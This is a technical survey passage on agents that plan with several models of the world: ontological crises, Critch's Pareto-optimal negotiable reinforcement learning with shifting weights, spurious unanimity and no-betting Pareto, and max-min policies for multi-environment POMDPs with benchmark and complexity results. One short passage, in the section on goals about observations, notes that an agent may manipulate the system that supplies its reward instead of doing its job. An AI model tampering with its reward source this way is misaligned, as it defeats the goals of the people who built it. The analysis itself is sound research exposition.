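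The method produces this result by design, since it ignores what the states are called. If "open" means nothing beyond its place in the old model, the two models are one model under different names, and nothing has gone wrong. A programmer who wants the actual valve open will disagree, because the new model corrected a mistake about which way the valve turns and the translation undid the correction. She would need some independent way to identify the valve in both models. Philosophers of science use the term *bridge law* for a rule that links a category in one theory to a category in another, and Pärnpuu argues that ontological crises are comparatively easy to resolve where such laws are available.

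Wentworth and Lorell give some reason to think that models often share their hidden variables. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they already divide up the world much as the adults around them do. But the valve's position fails Wentworth and Lorell's test for guaranteed translation, because the agent cannot recover it from any observation.

### Goals about observations alone

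An agent could avoid translation by having a goal about its observations, since every model has the same set of possible observation sequences. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises the values in a reward channel, works this way. In the corridor, the goal would be for the sensor to report the right end. The agent could then evaluate every policy in both models without any φ.

De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory. People who build an agent care about the changes it makes to its environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. If the signal comes from a system outside the agent, the agent may try to manipulate that system instead of doing the job. He wants the utility function to refer directly to changes in the environment.

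The valve example supports him. Nothing the robot observes depends on the valve, so a goal about observations would make the agent indifferent to it. The agent could still compare its policies, but the comparison would leave out the only thing its programmer cared about.

### An agent that never changes its ontology

De Blanc assumes that the agent replaces one ontology with another. An agent whose prior and utility function use the same ontology never does this. All the hypotheses in its prior describe the world in the same kinds of states, and evidence only shifts probability among them. So the utility function always applies, and the agent has no ontological crisis to resolve.

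Such an agent may still go wrong if all its hypotheses describe a four-cell corridor. Suppose that in each of them a move fails with probability 0.1. When the agent needs four moves to reach the right end, it concludes that one of them failed. The chance of needing exactly four moves is 3 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 0.22. After ten trips of exactly four moves, the agent has seen a result to which it assigned a probability of about one in four million. It still believes in four cells, because its prior contains no other corridor length.

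Pärnpuu reports a similar point by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky about a machine that is supposed to make diamonds and whose goal is defined in terms of carbon atoms. If the machine sees evidence of protons and electrons, it may conclude that the world still consists of atoms and that its inputs are an illusion. It would then try to produce diamonds in other possible worlds where its atomic model holds.

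How much the error in the agent's model matters depends on the policy. The agent expects "move right three times, then wait" to succeed with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73, but in the actual five-cell corridor this policy always stops one cell short. "Move right until the sensor reports the right end, then wait" reaches the end every time. The agent also ranks this second policy higher, with an estimated success probability of about 0.95, because the fourth step can make up for one failed move.

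## Negotiable reinforcement learning: one policy, two sets of beliefs

The sensor-guided policy did best in both corridors, so the agent could choose it without deciding how likely each corridor was. If a different policy is best under each model, the agent has to trade a gain under one against a loss under the other. In a 2017 paper, Critch works out how to make such a trade-off for two people who share a machine and disagree about how the world works. The same mathematics applies to one agent with two candidate models, but it then requires stronger assumptions about the utility functions.

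### Two owners and one robot

The owners could be a couple with a domestic robot or two states that build a powerful AI system together. They pick a policy in advance for the machine to follow. If they fail to agree, each may get a separate machine, and the two machines may work against each other.

Critch describes each owner's outlook as a POMDP with its own utility function. He requires the two POMDPs to be compatible, with the same actions, observations and number of steps, so both owners can evaluate every policy the machine might follow.

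A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy gives both owners a higher expected utility, where each owner calculates with his or her own model. (The usual definition is stricter. It also excludes a policy if some other policy is better for one owner and no worse for the other.)

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each of them gets utility 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. The robot's sensor will show the cake with a red or green tint. Alice gives red a probability of 0.9, while Bob gives it 0.1. They know each other's beliefs, and the tint doesn't affect how much either of them enjoys the cake.

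If Alice and Bob split the cake regardless of the tint, each gets a utility of 20. They could instead bet on the tint, so that Alice gets the whole cake on red and Bob gets it on green. Alice's expected utility is then 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and Bob's is also 27. With three possible divisions and two tints, there are 3² = 9 deterministic policies.

| On red | On green | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
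|---|---|---|---|
| all to Alice | all to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| all to Alice | split | 29 | 18 |
| all to Alice | all to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| split | all to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| all to Bob | all to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| split | all to Alice | 21 | 2 |
| split | split | 20 | 20 |
| all to Bob | split | 2 | 21 |
| all to Bob | all to Alice | 3 | 3 |

The first five policies are Pareto optimal. Each of the other four, including the even split, is worse for both owners than the bet.

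### Mixing policies

The owners can also let chance choose between policies. Critch assumes that the machine can generate a random number at the start and use it to commit to one policy for the whole run. If it follows π with probability p and π′ otherwise, the expected utility for owner j is

p · Eʲ[Uʲ; π] + (1 − p) · Eʲ[Uʲ; π′].

Each policy is a point on a graph with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. Mixing two policies can reach any point on the straight line between them, so the set of achievable points is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. The set is a polygon with deterministic policies at its corners. For the cake, its upper-right edge passes through (0, 30), (18, 29), (27, 27), (29, 18) and (30, 0).

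An agent with a single model can ignore randomised policies without loss, but two owners may want a randomised one. A fair coin toss between the policies with values (18, 29) and (27, 27) gives the owners 22.5 and 28 in expectation, and no deterministic policy gives both of them at least that much.

Critch's first lemma follows from convexity. A policy is Pareto optimal if and only if there are weights w¹ and w², neither of them negative and with a sum of 1, for which the policy maximises

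w¹ · E¹[U¹; π] + w² · E²[U²; π].

Every point on the upper-right edge of a convex polygon lies on a straight line that has the whole polygon on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weights. If the edge had a dent, a policy inside the dent could be Pareto optimal without maximising any weighted sum.

The bet on the tint has the highest weighted sum when Alice's weight, w¹, is between 2/11 and 9/11. Between 1/19 and 2/11, the best policy is to split the cake on red and give it all to Bob on green. Below 1/19, Bob gets the whole cake whatever the tint. The results for w¹ above 9/11 are the mirror image.

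### A hidden variable that selects the model

The weighted sum is also the value of the policy in a single, larger model, which is a mixture of the two owners' models. Before the first step, a hidden variable B takes the value 1 with probability w¹ and 2 with probability w². If B = j, the world follows owner j's model until the end, and Uʲ gives the value of the outcome. A state of the mixture is a pair (j, s), where s is a state from owner j's model and j never changes.

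The mixture is compatible with the two original models, so all three have the same set of policies. A policy is therefore Pareto optimal for the two owners if and only if it is optimal in the mixture for some choice of weights. The machine never observes B directly, so it can only draw conclusions about B from its observations.

Critch's printed definition contains an error. It gives the probability of observation o in state (j, s) as

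P(B = j) · Pʲ(o | s),

but the state (j, s) already specifies which model applies, so the correct probability is just Pʲ(o | s). With the extra factor, the probabilities of all the observations in a state add up to wʲ instead of 1. The weight would also count again at every observation. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the odds between the models start at 4 to 1. After ten observations that both models predict equally well, they should still be 4 to 1, but the extra factor would raise them to 4¹¹, or about 4 million to 1.

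The error does not affect the results, because each weight appears only once in the main theorem. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) define the mixture without the extra factor in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*.

### How the weights shift

A planner can find the best policy for a single POMDP one history at a time, working backwards from the last step. Critch applies this method to the mixture, which gives his main result, Theorem 8. After the actions a₁ … aᵢ₋₁ and the observations o₁ … oᵢ, a Pareto optimal policy chooses the next action, or a probability distribution over actions, to maximise

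w¹ · P¹(o₁ … oᵢ | do(a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)) · E¹[U¹ | history, next action]
+ w² · P²(o₁ … oᵢ | do(a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)) · E²[U² | history, next action].

The "do" means that the actions are given, so Pʲ is the probability of the observations in model j if the machine outputs those actions. The expectations assume that the machine then follows the rest of the policy.

Each owner's original weight is multiplied by the probability that the owner's model gave to what the machine has observed. This is Bayes' rule applied to the hidden variable B. The ratio of the two weights after a history is

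(w¹ / w²) × P¹(observations) / P²(observations),

so the weight moves towards the owner whose model predicted the observations better.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each. After a red tint, Alice's weight is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake is then worth 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, splitting it is worth 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10, and giving it all to Bob is worth 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, so the robot gives the cake to Alice. After a green tint, the same calculation leads the robot to give the cake to Bob.

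A better prediction gets Alice more cake as well as more trust in her model, a result Critch derives from Pareto optimality. Before the tint appears, Alice cares little about what happens on green because she doubts it will occur, so she will give up her share there in return for more on red. Bob would make the opposite trade. A Pareto optimal policy must already include every such bet that both owners would accept and the machine could settle.

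A robot cannot do this if it follows the economist John Harsanyi's well-known theorem and maximises a fixed weighted sum of its owners' utilities. Suppose it looks at the tint and then gives weight r to Alice's utility and 1 − r to Bob's. If r is between 1/3 and 2/3, it always splits the cake, and each owner gets 20. If r is higher, Alice always gets everything, and if it is lower, Bob does. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two divisions tie and the robot could use the tint to choose between them, but one owner still gets at most 20. Critch concludes that every such robot is worse than the bet for at least one owner.

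Fixed weights are correct if the owners have the same beliefs, the case Harsanyi's theorem covers. They are also correct if the owners disagree only about things that no observation can reveal. For example, every observation had the same probability under both models of the valve behind the corridor wall, so the ratio of their weights would never change.

Critch's wording of Theorem 8 is slightly too strong because it requires the best action even after histories the policy never reaches, where the choice of action cannot affect the policy's value. The theorem is correct for histories that can occur under the policy.

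### The frozen-lake experiment

Desai and colleagues tested the method in FrozenLake, a grid world from the OpenAI Gym collection of test environments. The machine can move north, south, east or west, and it can always observe its position. One owner wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so that a move fails with probability 0.2 and takes the machine to an unintended neighbouring square.

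The researchers calculated a policy with point-based value iteration, an approximate method that plans for a sample of possible beliefs, here 331. They ran the policy in a world where every move succeeds. The machine first headed for goal 2. By frame 9 it had made eight successful moves in a row, and it turned towards goal 1. A successful move has probability 1 in the first owner's model and 0.8 in the second's, so each one multiplies the ratio of the first owner's weight to the second's by 1.25, and eight multiply it by 1.25⁸, or about 6.

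In the slippery world, the first move failed. The first owner's model had given this a probability of 0, so that owner's weight fell to 0 and the machine went to goal 2. Later successes could not have restored the weight, because 0 multiplied by anything is still 0.

An owner who sees the machine turn away from their goal may want to end the arrangement. To find out when this might happen, Desai and colleagues ran 100 simulations from each situation along the two routes, using the losing owner's model. In the world without slips, the second owner's expected reward stayed high until frame 9, when it began to fall sharply. In the slippery world, the first owner's expected reward collapsed after the first move.

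The second owner has some reason to feel unlucky, because eight successes in a row are only weak evidence against this owner's model. Even on slippery ice, they have a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. The experiment measured the second owner's expectations but did not let either owner act on them.

The machine's behaviour follows from the theorem, so the experiment mainly shows what the shift in weights looks like in practice. The test is also simple, because the only thing hidden from the machine is which model is correct. In published reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), referees for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, asked for tests with more hidden states. One also objected to the name "reinforcement learning", since the machine calculates its policy from models it already has rather than learning from rewards.

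### Agreement for opposite reasons

An observer who considers red and green equally likely would value the bet at 0.5 × 30 = 15 for each owner, which is less than the 20 each would get from an even split. Alice and Bob both prefer the bet only because they disagree about which color is more likely.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that agreement of this kind should carry no weight. He criticizes the principle that an observer, such as a policymaker, must prefer one option to another if everyone in the group does. He calls unanimity *spurious* if people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it.

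In Mongin's example, the people of a poor country all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group thinks the bridge will bring in so many goods and people that the old way of life will disappear, and welcomes this. The other wants to preserve it and thinks the bridge will only make daily life a little more convenient. An international organisation has offered to build the bridge, and Mongin thinks it should not treat the unanimous preference as a reason to build it.

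Mongin argues that the observer needs a reason to prefer an option, and that people's preference for it is not in itself a reason. The observer therefore has to rely on the people's own reasons. If those reasons conflict, the observer needs a way to decide between them, which the principle does not supply. Mongin concludes only that the agreement does not support the bridge, not that the observer should oppose it.

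The cake has the same structure. The opposite of the bet is to give Bob the cake on red and Alice the cake on green. Owner j's expected gain from choosing the bet over its opposite is

[Pʲ(red) − Pʲ(green)] × [Uʲ(all to Alice) − Uʲ(all to Bob)].

For Alice this is 0.8 × 30 = 24. For Bob both factors are negative, and (−0.8) × (−30) is also 24. The owners have opposite beliefs and opposite interests, so they have the same preference.

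Mongin shows that in Savage's framework, two people with different probabilities and opposite preferences over some pair of outcomes will agree spuriously on infinitely many pairs of acts. Pareto optimality therefore leads to bets like the one in the cake example in many situations where the owners' beliefs differ.

Critch's mixture maximises an expected utility and gives weight to both owners, but an impossibility theorem that Mongin also discusses seems to rule this out. The theorem concerns an observer who wants to satisfy Savage's axioms and respect the unanimous preferences of a group whose members have different beliefs and utilities. Under some technical conditions, the observer must adopt one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. With a stronger unanimity requirement, there is no solution.

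The theorem does not apply to the mixture because it assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Mongin explicitly excludes utilities that depend on the state. In the mixture, giving the whole cake to Alice is worth 30 if B is 1 and 0 if B is 2.

### A test for bets

Economists have looked for a way to reject bets like this one without rejecting every agreement between people who have different beliefs. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) add a condition to unanimous preference. There must be at least one belief that, if everyone held it, would still lead them all to prefer the new option.

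One example is a bet on the price of oil. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is 1/3. Each stakes a dollar. Both expect to gain, but they couldn't if they agreed on the probability.

In another example, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose a $1 million investment if it fails. She thinks it has a 0.9 chance of success but does not want to risk her own money. Barry, who runs a venture capital fund, puts the chance at 0.3 and is willing to provide the $1 million in return for half the profit. Both would still want the deal if they shared Agnes's belief, so it passes the test.

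The bet on the cake fails the test against an even split, because Alice gains from it only if the probability of red is above 2/3, and Bob gains only if it is below 1/3. No other policy passes either. The even split gives the owners a total utility of 40 and any other division gives 30, so under a shared belief no policy can give both of them more than 20.

The 50-50 observer prefers a split to the bet because half a cake has more than half the utility of a whole one. If half a cake had utility 15, the observer would be indifferent between the bet and the split. The bet exposes both owners to a risk that a split avoids, and each accepts it because they think the odds favour them.

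Mongin's objection covers more cases than this test does. In a second version of the bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group welcomes the first effect and regrets the second, the other group does the opposite, and on balance both want the bridge. Mongin thinks this agreement is spurious too, but Gilboa and colleagues accept trades that result from different tastes, such as an apple for a banana. Their position is easier to defend because neither trader has to be wrong about anything, whereas Alice and Bob cannot both be right about the tint.

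Critch could reply that he is asking which policy two parties could agree on, while Mongin's observer asks what would be good for a group. If the robot refuses to bet, both owners expect to do worse, and they may decide not to share a robot at all. Mongin distinguishes the principle he attacks from the political principle that people's joint decisions should stand, and he does not think spurious unanimity refutes the political one. Alice and Bob's agreement can therefore justify carrying out the bet even though it is not evidence that the bet will benefit them.

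Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the test might be too narrow for people who do not reason with precise Bayesian probabilities. A more serious difficulty for compatible models is that the test requires everyone to agree on the set of possible states. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement matters. If someone adds a state in which a deal brings everyone eternal bliss, the deal passes, because the shared belief can make that state very likely.

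Compatible POMDPs need not have any states in common. The observer could calculate the figure of 15 because Alice and Bob describe the division of the cake in the same terms. If Bob's model contained nothing that corresponds to the outcomes Alice cares about, U¹ would not assign values to its states, so an observer could not work out what the bet is worth to Alice if Bob is right.

### What the owners have to know

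Critch does not consider Pareto optimality a complete solution to the owners' problem. A policy that always gives Alice the whole cake is also Pareto optimal, but Bob would never agree to it. Choosing the weights, whether by a vote or by Nash bargaining, is a separate problem that someone still has to solve.

Each owner also has a fallback position, which is what they would get if negotiations failed. Suppose Alice and Bob could each get half a cake elsewhere, with utility 20. Of the five Pareto optimal policies in the table, only the bet is then acceptable to both.

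Choosing weights does not always lead to an acceptable policy. If Alice's weight is exactly 2/11, the bet has the same weighted sum as the policy "split on red, all to Bob on green", and so does every random mixture of the two. Alice will accept a mixture only if it gives the bet a probability of at least 2/9, since otherwise she expects less than 20, but Theorem 8 does not distinguish between the mixtures. Critch suggests changing the utility functions slightly so that the edge of the polygon becomes a curve and each choice of weights picks out a single point on it.

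Another limit is the assumption that the owners have common knowledge of each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has watched the sensor work and Alice has not, she should treat his belief as evidence and revise her own. Critch suggests that she might even accept a lower weight in return for Bob's information.

Mongin gives an example of how agreement can mislead when people have private information. An urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each person whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Someone who drew black expects the total to be 0, and someone who drew white expects it to be 1. If both answer "odd", the observer can infer that both drew white, so the total is 2 and both are wrong. They would have changed their minds if they had heard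 each other's answers.

Critch's assumption excludes such cases, but it also limits who the owners can be. Mongin cites Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that if two people start with the same prior probabilities, and their updated probabilities are common knowledge, those updated probabilities must be equal. Owners who know each other's beliefs and still disagree must therefore have started from different priors.

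The owners also have to report their beliefs precisely and honestly. One NIPS referee thought the shifting weights would discourage cheating, since an owner benefits from supplying a model that predicts well. Critch is less confident and lists dishonest reports among the unsolved problems.

The cake example supports Critch. Suppose the weights are equal, Alice is honest, and Bob pretends to think that red and green are equally likely. After red, the weights are 0.45 for Alice and 0.25 for Bob. A split is then worth 0.7 × 20 = 14, slightly more than the 13.5 from giving Alice everything, so the robot splits the cake. After green, Bob still gets the whole cake. Bob's expected utility by his real beliefs rises from 27 to 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29, while Alice's by her own beliefs falls from 27 to 18.

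### Weights as one agent's credences

A single agent that is unsure between two models can treat wʲ as its *credence*, or degree of belief, that model j is correct. The hidden variable B then represents an actual question about the world, and the shift in weights is ordinary learning from evidence. Mongin's objection no longer applies in its original form, because the agent has one set of beliefs covering both models and does not rely on an agreement between two parties.

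This reading requires the two utility functions to have a common unit. Two owners do not need one, since they can adjust the weights. If Bob's utilities were 300, 200 and 0 instead of 30, 20 and 0, the owners could change their weights from 1/2 each to 10/11 for Alice and 1/11 for Bob, and the ranking of policies would stay the same. An agent with a credence of 0.5 in each model cannot make that adjustment without misstating its beliefs. If it multiplies U² by 10 and keeps its credences the same, the best policy changes from the bet to "split on red, all to Bob on green". Adding a constant to U² does not change the ranking, because it raises the value of every policy by the same amount.

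The two utility functions should also express the same goal. Suppose the robot itself considers Alice's and Bob's models of the sensor equally likely and cares equally about both people's enjoyment. Splitting the cake is then worth 20 + 20 = 40 in either model, and giving it all to one person is worth 30. The robot therefore splits the cake whatever the tint, which affects only its beliefs about the sensor.

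The robot would choose the bet only if it cared about Alice alone in one model and about Bob alone in the other. A red tint would then be evidence about whose enjoyment matters. Critch points out that many people think it is a mistake to combine facts and values this way. He also suggests that a person who acts like this might feel that observing the world answers moral questions.

A single goal may still need two utility functions if the models have different ontologies. De Blanc's translated utilities share a scale and are supposed to express the same goal, so an agent could weight them by its credences, but the result depends on how good the translation is. Suppose the agent with the valve has credence 0.3 in the model where moving right opens the valve and 0.7 in the one where moving left does. If the goal is to have the actual valve open, ending with a move to the right has expected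 utility 0.3 and ending with a move to the left has 0.7. With de Blanc's translated goal, ending with a move to the right has utility 1 in both models, so the agent moves right whatever its credences are.

An agent without credences could instead choose the policy whose lowest value across the models is highest. It would not need weights, but it would still have to compare values from different models.

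## Multi-environment POMDPs: one policy for several experts' models

An agent that has no credences in its models can judge each policy by its lowest value across those models. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) studies this rule for a planner who has consulted several experts and has no reason to trust one more than another.

The main example is an endangered bird that feral cats hunt. The bird's population is low, medium or high, but the planner observes only "low" or "high". At each step the planner either controls the cats, at a cost of 5, or does nothing. Expert 1 thinks controlling the cats does little for a low population, which would still have a 0.6 chance of staying low. Expert 2 puts that chance at 0.2. Expert 3 agrees with Expert 1 about the cats but thinks a medium population is more likely to be observed as "high" than as "low". Each expert's opinion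 is a separate POMDP, and the planner needs one policy for all three.

### The max-min rule

A *multi-environment POMDP* is a finite list of compatible POMDPs that also have the same states. The models may differ in how states change, what the agent observes, what it earns and where it starts. The best achievable value is

V* = max over π of [min over i of Vᵢ(π)],

where Vᵢ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π in model i. V* is a guarantee, because a policy that achieves it has an expected reward at least this high in every model on the list.

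*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Cano and colleagues, 2026) defends the rule for cases where nobody can justify a particular set of probabilities for the models. If the planner assigns probabilities anyway and maximises the average, the resulting policy can have a good average and still do terribly in one model.

### Press-only and wait-only

Suppose an agent chooses once between pressing and waiting. In Model 1, pressing gives a reward of 1 and waiting gives 0. In Model 2, the rewards are swapped. Choosing either action with certainty guarantees only 0. If the agent presses with probability p, its expected reward is p in Model 1 and 1 − p in Model 2, and the lower of these is highest when p is 0.5. Flipping a fair coin therefore guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. Bovy and colleagues use the same example with a reward of −1 for the wrong action, and a fair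 coin is again the only optimal policy.

An agent with credences would never need the coin. If its credence in Model 1 is 0.6, a press is worth 0.6 and the coin toss is worth 0.5. The coin helps under the max-min rule because the correct model does not depend on how the coin lands. If an opponent could choose the model after seeing the toss, the guarantee would fall back to 0.

Now add a sensor that reads "1" or "2" and identifies the correct model with probability 0.9.

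| On reading "1" | On reading "2" | Value in Model 1 | Value in Model 2 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| press | press | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| press | wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| wait | press | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| wait | wait | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Following the sensor guarantees 0.9. No randomised policy can beat this, because any policy's values in the two models add up to at most 1.8. Randomising becomes useful again if the sensor is less reliable in one of the models. With an accuracy of 0.9 in Model 1 and 0.6 in Model 2, following the sensor guarantees 0.6. The agent can raise this to 9/13, or about 0.69, by always waiting on "2" and pressing on "1" with probability 10/13.

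More readings also help. If the sensor has an accuracy of 0.9 in both models, following the majority of three independent readings guarantees about 0.97. This holds only if the same model is correct throughout. Some methods for POMDPs with uncertain probabilities let the correct model change at every step, so only the last reading would be informative and the guarantee would stay at 0.9. Bovy and colleagues consider such methods too cautious for experts' models, since an expert who is right about the cats today will still be right tomorrow.

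Under the max-min rule, the agent's options have to be whole policies, and it has to choose one before it reads the sensor. If it read "1" first and then applied the rule to the two models, both would still be possible, and the rule would ignore that one is now much more likely. The agent would toss a coin and waste the reading. An agent with credences can plan one step at a time because it uses Bayes' rule to update them after each observation.

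The best common policy may also consist of actions that no expert would recommend. Brice and colleagues describe a problem in which a coin toss between the best action in each model guarantees 0.5, while a coin toss between two other actions, neither of them best in either model, guarantees 0.75. For example, one of these other actions could be worth 0.9 in Model 1 and 0.6 in Model 2, and the other 0.6 in Model 1 and 0.9 in Model 2. A planner who considered only each expert's favourite action would miss the better policy.

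### An adversary who picks the initial belief

Bovy and colleagues solve these problems by turning the list of models into one *adversarial-belief POMDP*. This is a POMDP with a set of possible initial *beliefs* (probability distributions over states) instead of a single one, and an adversary picks the belief that is worst for the agent's policy.

The conversion works as follows:

1. As in Critch's mixture, each state of the new POMDP pairs an original state with the number of a model.
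2. Each model also gets a special starting state. The adversary's belief assigns probabilities to these starting states.
3. At the first step the agent has only one action, sees a blank observation and earns nothing. The chosen model then supplies the initial state and everything that follows.
4. If rewards lose value with each step by a discount factor γ, the conversion divides them by γ to make up for the extra step.

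The adversary gains nothing by spreading its belief over several models. If it gives model i the probability wᵢ, the policy's expected reward is the average of the values Vᵢ(π) with weights wᵢ, which cannot be lower than the smallest Vᵢ(π). A policy therefore has the same worst-case value whether the adversary chooses a belief or a single model, so the two problems have the same optimal policies.

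The adversary's probabilities help in calculating the answer. In the example without a sensor, suppose the adversary must announce w, the probability of Model 1, before the agent chooses. The agent can get the larger of w and 1 − w. The adversary minimises this by choosing w = 0.5, which leaves the agent 0.5, the same value the coin guarantees. These two values are always equal, by the min-max theorem of game theory. Given the values of the relevant deterministic policies, both the adversary's probabilities and the agent's randomisation can be found by linear programming, a standard method for optimisation problems with linear constraints.

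These probabilities are the belief under which the agent can earn the least, not an estimate of which model is correct. With the sensor that has accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6, the adversary gives Model 1 a probability of 4/13, although nothing in the problem suggests that Model 2 is more likely.

The agent also needs little randomness. Brice and colleagues prove that with n models, some optimal policy randomises over at most n deterministic policies. With two models, a best point lies on an edge of a polygon like Critch's, and the agent can reach it by mixing the two policies at the ends of that edge.

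### Benchmark results

Bovy and colleagues built their solver, AB-HSVI, on heuristic search value iteration, an existing POMDP method. The solver keeps a lower and an upper bound on the achievable value. After each round of search, it recalculates the adversary's worst belief and continues from there until the bounds nearly meet.

One test was a version of RockSample, in which an agent moves around a grid of rocks. Sampling a good rock gives a reward of 10, and sampling a bad one gives a reward of −10. The agent can check a rock from a distance, but the check is less reliable from further away. The planner is given the number of good rocks but not which ones they are, so each possible set of good rocks is a separate model. In the results below, exactly one rock is good.

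| Grid and rocks | Best value if the model is known | Guarantee of the common policy | Worst value when planning for a wrong model | Time for separate plans | Time for the common policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3, 2 rocks | 16.31 to 17.65 | 15.55 | −1.35 | 20 s | 42 s |
| 3 × 3, 3 rocks | 15.88 to 17.60 | 14.17 | −0.88 | 44 s | 775 s |
| 3 × 3, 4 rocks | 17.17 to 18.07 | 14.37 | −1.35 | 44 s | 2,841 s |
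| 6 × 6, 2 rocks | 14.78 to 16.01 | 14.09 | −2.04 | 403 s | 1,008 s |

The common policy does almost as well as one planned with the correct model, because the agent can check the rocks before it commits. Its advantage over a policy planned with a wrong model is less impressive than it looks, because a planner that is certain which rock is good has no reason to check any of them. A planner that gave every model the same probability would also check, but Bovy and colleagues do not report how well that would do.

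Computing time rises steeply with the number of models. With five rocks on the 3 × 3 grid, the solver ran out of time after an hour. By then it had found a policy that guarantees 10.94, but the best possible guarantee could be as high as about 16.1.

The other test used randomly generated versions of the bird problem in seven sizes. Within the hour, the solver finished five of the seven when the experts disagreed only about observations, two when they disagreed only about the effects of actions, and one when they disagreed about both. Bovy and colleagues conclude that disagreement about observations is easier to handle. They also searched for difficult cases among 100 random problems with three states, three actions and three experts who disagreed about the effects of actions. The solver needed more than 30 seconds for only 35 of them.

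The paper's results conflict on whether planners should write RockSample as one adversarial-belief POMDP or as a list of models. According to the main text, the single POMDP is faster in all but two cases, but in the appendix figures the list is faster in five of seven cases.

Brice and colleagues wrote an exact algorithm for problems with a fixed number of steps. It works backwards from the last step, records what each partial policy would earn in every model, and discards a partial policy if another earns at least as much in all of them. On a two-step robot-navigation problem, the exact algorithm took 0.02 seconds and AB-HSVI took 304 seconds. On a RockSample problem with 35 models, 574 states and five steps, the exact algorithm finished in 13 minutes, while AB-HSVI reached the one-hour limit. The comparison somewhat favours the exact algorithm, since AB-HSVI is meant for problems with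 discounted rewards and no fixed end. The longest problem the exact algorithm solved had only seven steps.

### The cost of finding the common policy

To measure how much computation this takes, computer scientists ask how hard it is to decide whether any policy guarantees at least a given value. A problem is in *P* if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is in *NP* if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and in *PSPACE* if a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. The *complete* problems in NP or PSPACE are the hardest in their class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for them.

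The results for a fixed number of steps are as follows.

| Kind of problem | One model | Several models |
|---|---|---|
| Fully observable: the agent sees the state | P | PSPACE-complete |
| Deterministic POMDP: only the initial state is random | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Blind: every observation is the same | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| General POMDP | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

In the general case, adding models does not move the problem into a harder complexity class. Brice and colleagues prove this with a procedure that avoids storing a full policy, which can be too long to store. The procedure guesses n deterministic policies one action at a time. When it completes a branch, it stores the branch's expected reward under each model and erases the branch. At the end, it checks whether some mixture of the n policies reaches the target in every model.

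Fully observable problems become much harder because the agent sees the state but has to infer from how the states change which model is correct. The model's identity therefore acts as a hidden state. In their later paper on complexity, Bovy and colleagues explain the pattern by considering an adversary that chooses a model at random. A random choice among deterministic POMDPs gives another deterministic POMDP with more states. Such problems have optimal policies with short descriptions, so a computer can guess n of them and check the best mixture by linear programming. The same argument works for blind problems, where a deterministic policy is a sequence of actions. It fails for fully observable problems because a random choice among them gives a partly observable problem.

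Bovy and colleagues consider fully observable models that have the same state transitions and rewards and differ only in which observation each state produces. Finding a common policy for these models is already PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. This matters for options built from an interface because compatible models share the symbol "light", but one expert may take it to mean a full battery and another a low one.

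Other disagreements barely complicate planning. Suppose the models differ only in the probability that the sensor reveals the state, and within each model this probability is the same for every state. More information cannot hurt the agent, so the planner needs to solve only the model where the sensor is least likely to reveal the state.

Restricting the agent to simple policies can make planning harder. Suppose the agent acts twice and observes nothing useful. Pressing twice yields a reward of 1 in Model 1, and waiting twice yields a reward of 1 in Model 2. An agent that tosses one coin and repeats the chosen action guarantees an expected reward of 0.5 in either model. An agent that cannot remember its first action has to toss a separate coin each time, which guarantees only 0.25.

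For one model, finding the best policy that uses only the latest observation and the step number is NP-complete, except in fully observable problems, where it is easier. For several models, Bovy and colleagues prove that it is complete for ∃ℝ, a class between NP and PSPACE whose problems amount to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. In blind problems, it is NP-complete again if the agent has at least as many memory states as there are models, since it can then remember which policy it drew. That much memory is not enough in general, because the agent may need it to keep track of observations.

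### What the experts have to agree on

The definition requires all the models to have the same states, but the planner can still include experts with different ontologies by combining their models' states into one set. It keeps the states of different models separate even where the names coincide, and each model starts in its own part of the set and never leaves it. For example, the four-cell and five-cell corridors together have nine cells. Formally, each model also needs entries for the cells it never reaches, but any entries will do because they cannot affect the value of a policy. Under the definition that Brice and colleagues use, the union is even simpler because it is a single POMDP with several possible starting states.

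The observations still have to come from the shared interface. If each of the nine cells had its own sensor reading, the agent would know at once which corridor it was in. The union also doesn't specify how the two sets of cells correspond. The right ends of the two corridors are different cells, and someone has to assign a reward to each.

Bovy and colleagues also assume, unless they say otherwise, that the agent can take every action in every state. The artificial first step in their conversion is an exception, but it is harmless because all the models restrict the agent in the same way there. The definition as it stands does not cover experts who disagree about whether a locked button can be pressed.

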